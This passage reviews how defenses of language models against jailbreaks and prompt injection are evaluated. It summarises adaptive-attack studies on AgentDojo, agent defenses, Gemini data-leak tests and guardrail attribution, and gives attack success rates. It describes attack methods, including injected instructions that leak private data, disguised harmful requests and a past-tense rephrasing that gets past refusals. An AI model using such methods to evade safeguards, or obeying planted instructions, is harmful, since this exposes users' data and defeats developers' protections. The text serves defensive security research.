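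An agent's success also needs checking before other papers cite it as a break. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used simplified versions of some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a success on their benchmark does not conclusively show that the published defense is broken. Researchers should first repeat the attack on the designers' own trained network and confirm that every altered image stays within the limit. If the agent fails, they can run it on a similar defense already known to be broken, as a positive control.

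## The same norms applied to language-model defenses

AutoAttack and RobustBench work because researchers agree on what an attacker may do to an image and on what counts as a mistake. Researchers who defend language models have no such agreement, and two papers can report very different figures for the same defense.

Most of these defenses address one of two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developers want it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while working for the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, because it can act on the planted instructions by sending messages or moving money.

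Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds, so a lower rate is better for the defense. Like measured robust accuracy, it can make a defense look stronger than it is, because a better attack might succeed more often.

### What changes with a language model

The first difference is that attackers of language models usually have no limit and may write any text they like, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. With image classifiers, researchers can check a test by removing the limit on the attack, which should then always succeed. If it doesn't, the test is faulty. But in early 2025, even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without a lot of manual work, so a failed attack revealed little about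 either the defense or the test.

Success is also harder to judge. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and some replies are neither refusals nor useful to the attacker. Most recent papers use another language model to judge replies. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing, and a company can update a model used as a judge between one paper's tests and the next. Some benchmarks also count copying copyrighted text as a failure, even if developers never trained the model to avoid it.

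The defended model may change too. After a 2023 paper showed that certain attacks worked on proprietary models, some of the models became resistant to those attacks. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had only added a filter.

Many papers test a defense on a fixed set of attack prompts that worked on earlier models. A newer model may resist all of them without any defense. Fixed tests can also produce success rates too low to distinguish one defense from another. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li describe a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can change its approach after seeing the defender's replies. Counting only the attacker's first message gives a success rate between 0% and 1%, which makes every defender look good.

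### Twelve defenses with near-zero claims

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These defenses add instructions to the prompt, retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or rely on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defense, gave it a large budget, and reached success rates above 90% for most of the twelve. They checked the successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes raised their score without actually succeeding.

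The researchers tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained model. The other seven, listed in the table below, can be added to an existing model, so they also ran the same models without a defense. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test cases. A case counts as a success if any attempt works, so the success rates are shares of test cases, not of attempts. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

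| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
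| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. A paper that tested a new defense only on that model and with that attack could report a perfect result even if the defense did nothing. Readers could see this if the paper also reported the result for the undefended model.

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. GPT-5 Mini with no defense did almost as well against the search, at 75%, and completed 72% of the ordinary tasks. Changing the base model can therefore matter as much as adding the defense, and a figure measured on one model is a poor baseline for a defense tested on another.

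Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, offer no improvement over the undefended model. Their results for GPT-5 Mini support this less well, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The small number of cases alone can't explain a gap that large. However, the search's results varied considerably between runs, and they expect that a larger budget would raise its success rate on this model.

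They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents for prizes, without being told whether a defense was in place. People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. For five defenses, the competition included the same task with and without the defense. In 17 of 30 such comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. MELON was the clearest exception, with a smaller share of submissions succeeding against it on five of six models. Participants differed in skill and effort, so the higher success rates do not mean that the defenses helped the attackers.

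#### Tables that keep the original figures

MetaSecAlign shows how copying a defense's original figure into a later paper can mislead. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, and its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for the original Llama model. A new defense that allowed only 20% of attacks to succeed under an equally strong search would be a large advance, but a table that listed MetaSecAlign at 2% would make the new defense look ten times worse.

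The twelve corrected figures cannot be used to rank the defenses either. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's way of testing. For example, Circuit Breakers' 100% failure rate on a jailbreak benchmark cannot be compared with PIGuard's 71% on AgentDojo. A new paper should give each corrected figure with its benchmark, base model and attack, and rank only defenses that share all three.

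The study also leaves out some possible baselines, namely defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so that injected text cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the study's attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. A paper proposing a new prompt-injection defense therefore needs to compare it with these defenses on tasks that both can do, and to report the number of completed tasks beside the attack success rate.

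### Eight defenses of agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result seven months earlier, with much smaller models, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of those on an agent built on Llama3-8B, whose conversation format did not fit the other two. The 100 test cases came from a benchmark of injected instructions, half of them meant to cause direct harm and half to steal data. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tools that the attacker wanted, which is easier to judge than whether a reply is harmful.

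The benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the first agent and 9% on the second when neither had a defense. Most defenses lowered the rate on the first agent, and further training on attacked examples reduced it to 12%. Adaptive attacks with white-box access succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defense on both agents.

A defense that left the second agent's original 9% unchanged would look strong in a table, although the figure was low because of the agent and the weak attack. One defense in the study was a Protect AI detector that Nasr and colleagues later included among their twelve. It flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on the first agent and 10% on the second. A table should not give the 61% as the detector's performance against an attacker who knows about it.

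The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the ordinary attacks did on undefended agents, but this does not prove that the defenses made the agents weaker. The 56% and 9% come from the ordinary attacks, and an adapted attack might have done as well or better against an undefended agent. To measure how much protection a defense still provides, researchers have to run an equally strong attack on the undefended agent. Zhan and colleagues also caution against ranking the defenses by how well they resisted the ordinary attacks, partly because the study did not measure how much each one interferes with normal use.

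### Fixed and adaptive tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations containing private information, such as a passport number. The attacker tried to make the model leak this information by email or through a calendar entry. An attack succeeded only if the model made a correct function call containing the private data, and the same injected text had to work across conversations the attacker had not seen.

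Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. In the non-adaptive test, they developed each attack against the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. In the adaptive test, they developed the attack with the defense in place. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, but the non-adaptive version did better in the other eight. They suspect that some defenses gave the search misleading feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does with images. Researchers should therefore run both versions and count a case as a success for the attacker if either works.

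The difference was much larger for Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on examples of prompt injection. A fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded in 94.6% of cases in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in the email scenario. The fixed set covered other tools and more kinds of private data, so the figures are not exactly comparable. They nevertheless say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

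The choice of adaptive attack also mattered. Another of the three attacks succeeded in 98.6% of calendar cases on Gemini 2.0 and in none on Gemini 2.5. If this attack had been the only test, the training would have appeared to solve the problem.

One of the eight defenses was a warning, placed after the untrusted material, that told the model not to reveal private information. Combining it with the new training gives four results for the strongest attack in the calendar scenario:

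| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The separate results show that the warning accounts for nearly all of the drop from 100% to 6.2%, which a paper could otherwise have credited to the combined defense. They don't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues think this partly offset the gain in robustness. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

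### Refusals that the guardrail did not cause

Many developers protect a model with a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. The model has usually also been trained to refuse such requests. If a paper reports only how often the whole system refuses, readers may credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, count the requests a guardrail blocks separately from those the model refuses. When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the model. They count the exact copies of that message, then use a judge to count refusals among the model's own replies. No request can fall into both groups, and the method also works on stored replies.

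WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, was tested with two open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests at a time. Some tests presented the request in an image, and the others presented it as text disguised by one of two published methods.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
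| The disguised text that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The guardrail's share of refusals still does not measure how much it added, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests without the guardrail, and attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the disguise. When the guardrail checked what the attacker had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests but lowered the success rates by only 9 to 20 percentage points, so many of the blocked requests would evidently have failed without it.

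The last row of the table describes a mistake in the evaluation. In real use, a guardrail receives only the disguised text, but a benchmark also stores the original request, and its code may pass the original to the guardrail instead. When this happened, attack success fell to 1%. A stronger attack would not reveal the error, because the guardrail would still receive the plain request and block it, however well the attacker disguised it. The 2019 guidelines warn against a different mistake, which is withholding information from the attacker.

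The error can also reverse a comparison. SemanticSmooth is a defense that rewrites the attacker's text several times and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Against one of the disguises, attacks on the two models succeeded 3% of the time with SemanticSmooth and 1% with WildGuard when both defenses had access to the original request. When they had only the disguised text, the rate was 2% for SemanticSmooth but 48% and 44% for WildGuard. SemanticSmooth did much worse against the other disguise, so it isn't the better defense in general.

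Zhang and colleagues found that the benchmark and some other published test code store the original and disguised requests in a way that makes the mix-up easy. They found no published result that the mix-up had inflated, and their only case comes from their own measurements. They also warn that a system can get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. On the Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety figure refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests. A fair table therefore needs to include results for the undefended model, the requests blocked by the guardrail itself, and the refusal rate on harmless requests.

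### Simpler tests or more realistic ones

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should respond to these difficulties by making the tests simpler. They argue that each study should measure something narrow and clear, such as whether a model can be made to use a slur, instead of combining toxicity, fairness and copyright in a single score. They would also prefer that academics work on open models that others can download, with shared code and public leaderboards, rather than compete to break the newest proprietary system.

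One of their suggestions would restore the check that disappeared with the perturbation limit. Researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a specific hidden input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so any failure to extract the key would be a failure of the attack. No judge would have to decide whether the reply was harmful. However, a model trained to hide a key may not resemble one trained to refuse dangerous requests, so an attack that works well on the first could still be weak on the second.

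The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves, is that simple tests can miss the attacks that matter, so a defense could rank first on them and still fail in ordinary use. Real systems combine a model with filters, monitoring and other software, and attackers can exploit how these parts interact. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours or weather changed. People also found that putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past many leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

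The two aims conflict less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. The Gemini tests used realistic tasks, and a program could still check whether the private data had left the conversation. However, outsiders cannot reproduce the tests on the same internal version of the model. Anyone can run AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues still had to replace its fixed attacks with their own. A realistic jailbreak test usually needs a judge, so researchers have to report which judge they used and check a sample of the decisions by hand.

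Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outside researchers, who had re-evaluated image defenses, would rarely do the same for language-model defenses, because the models take so much computing and the attacks are inefficient. Zhan and colleagues published their attacks on eight defenses the following month. Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve came out in October and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Computing demands may still limit who can do this work. Zhan and colleagues, at a university, used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Nasr's group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
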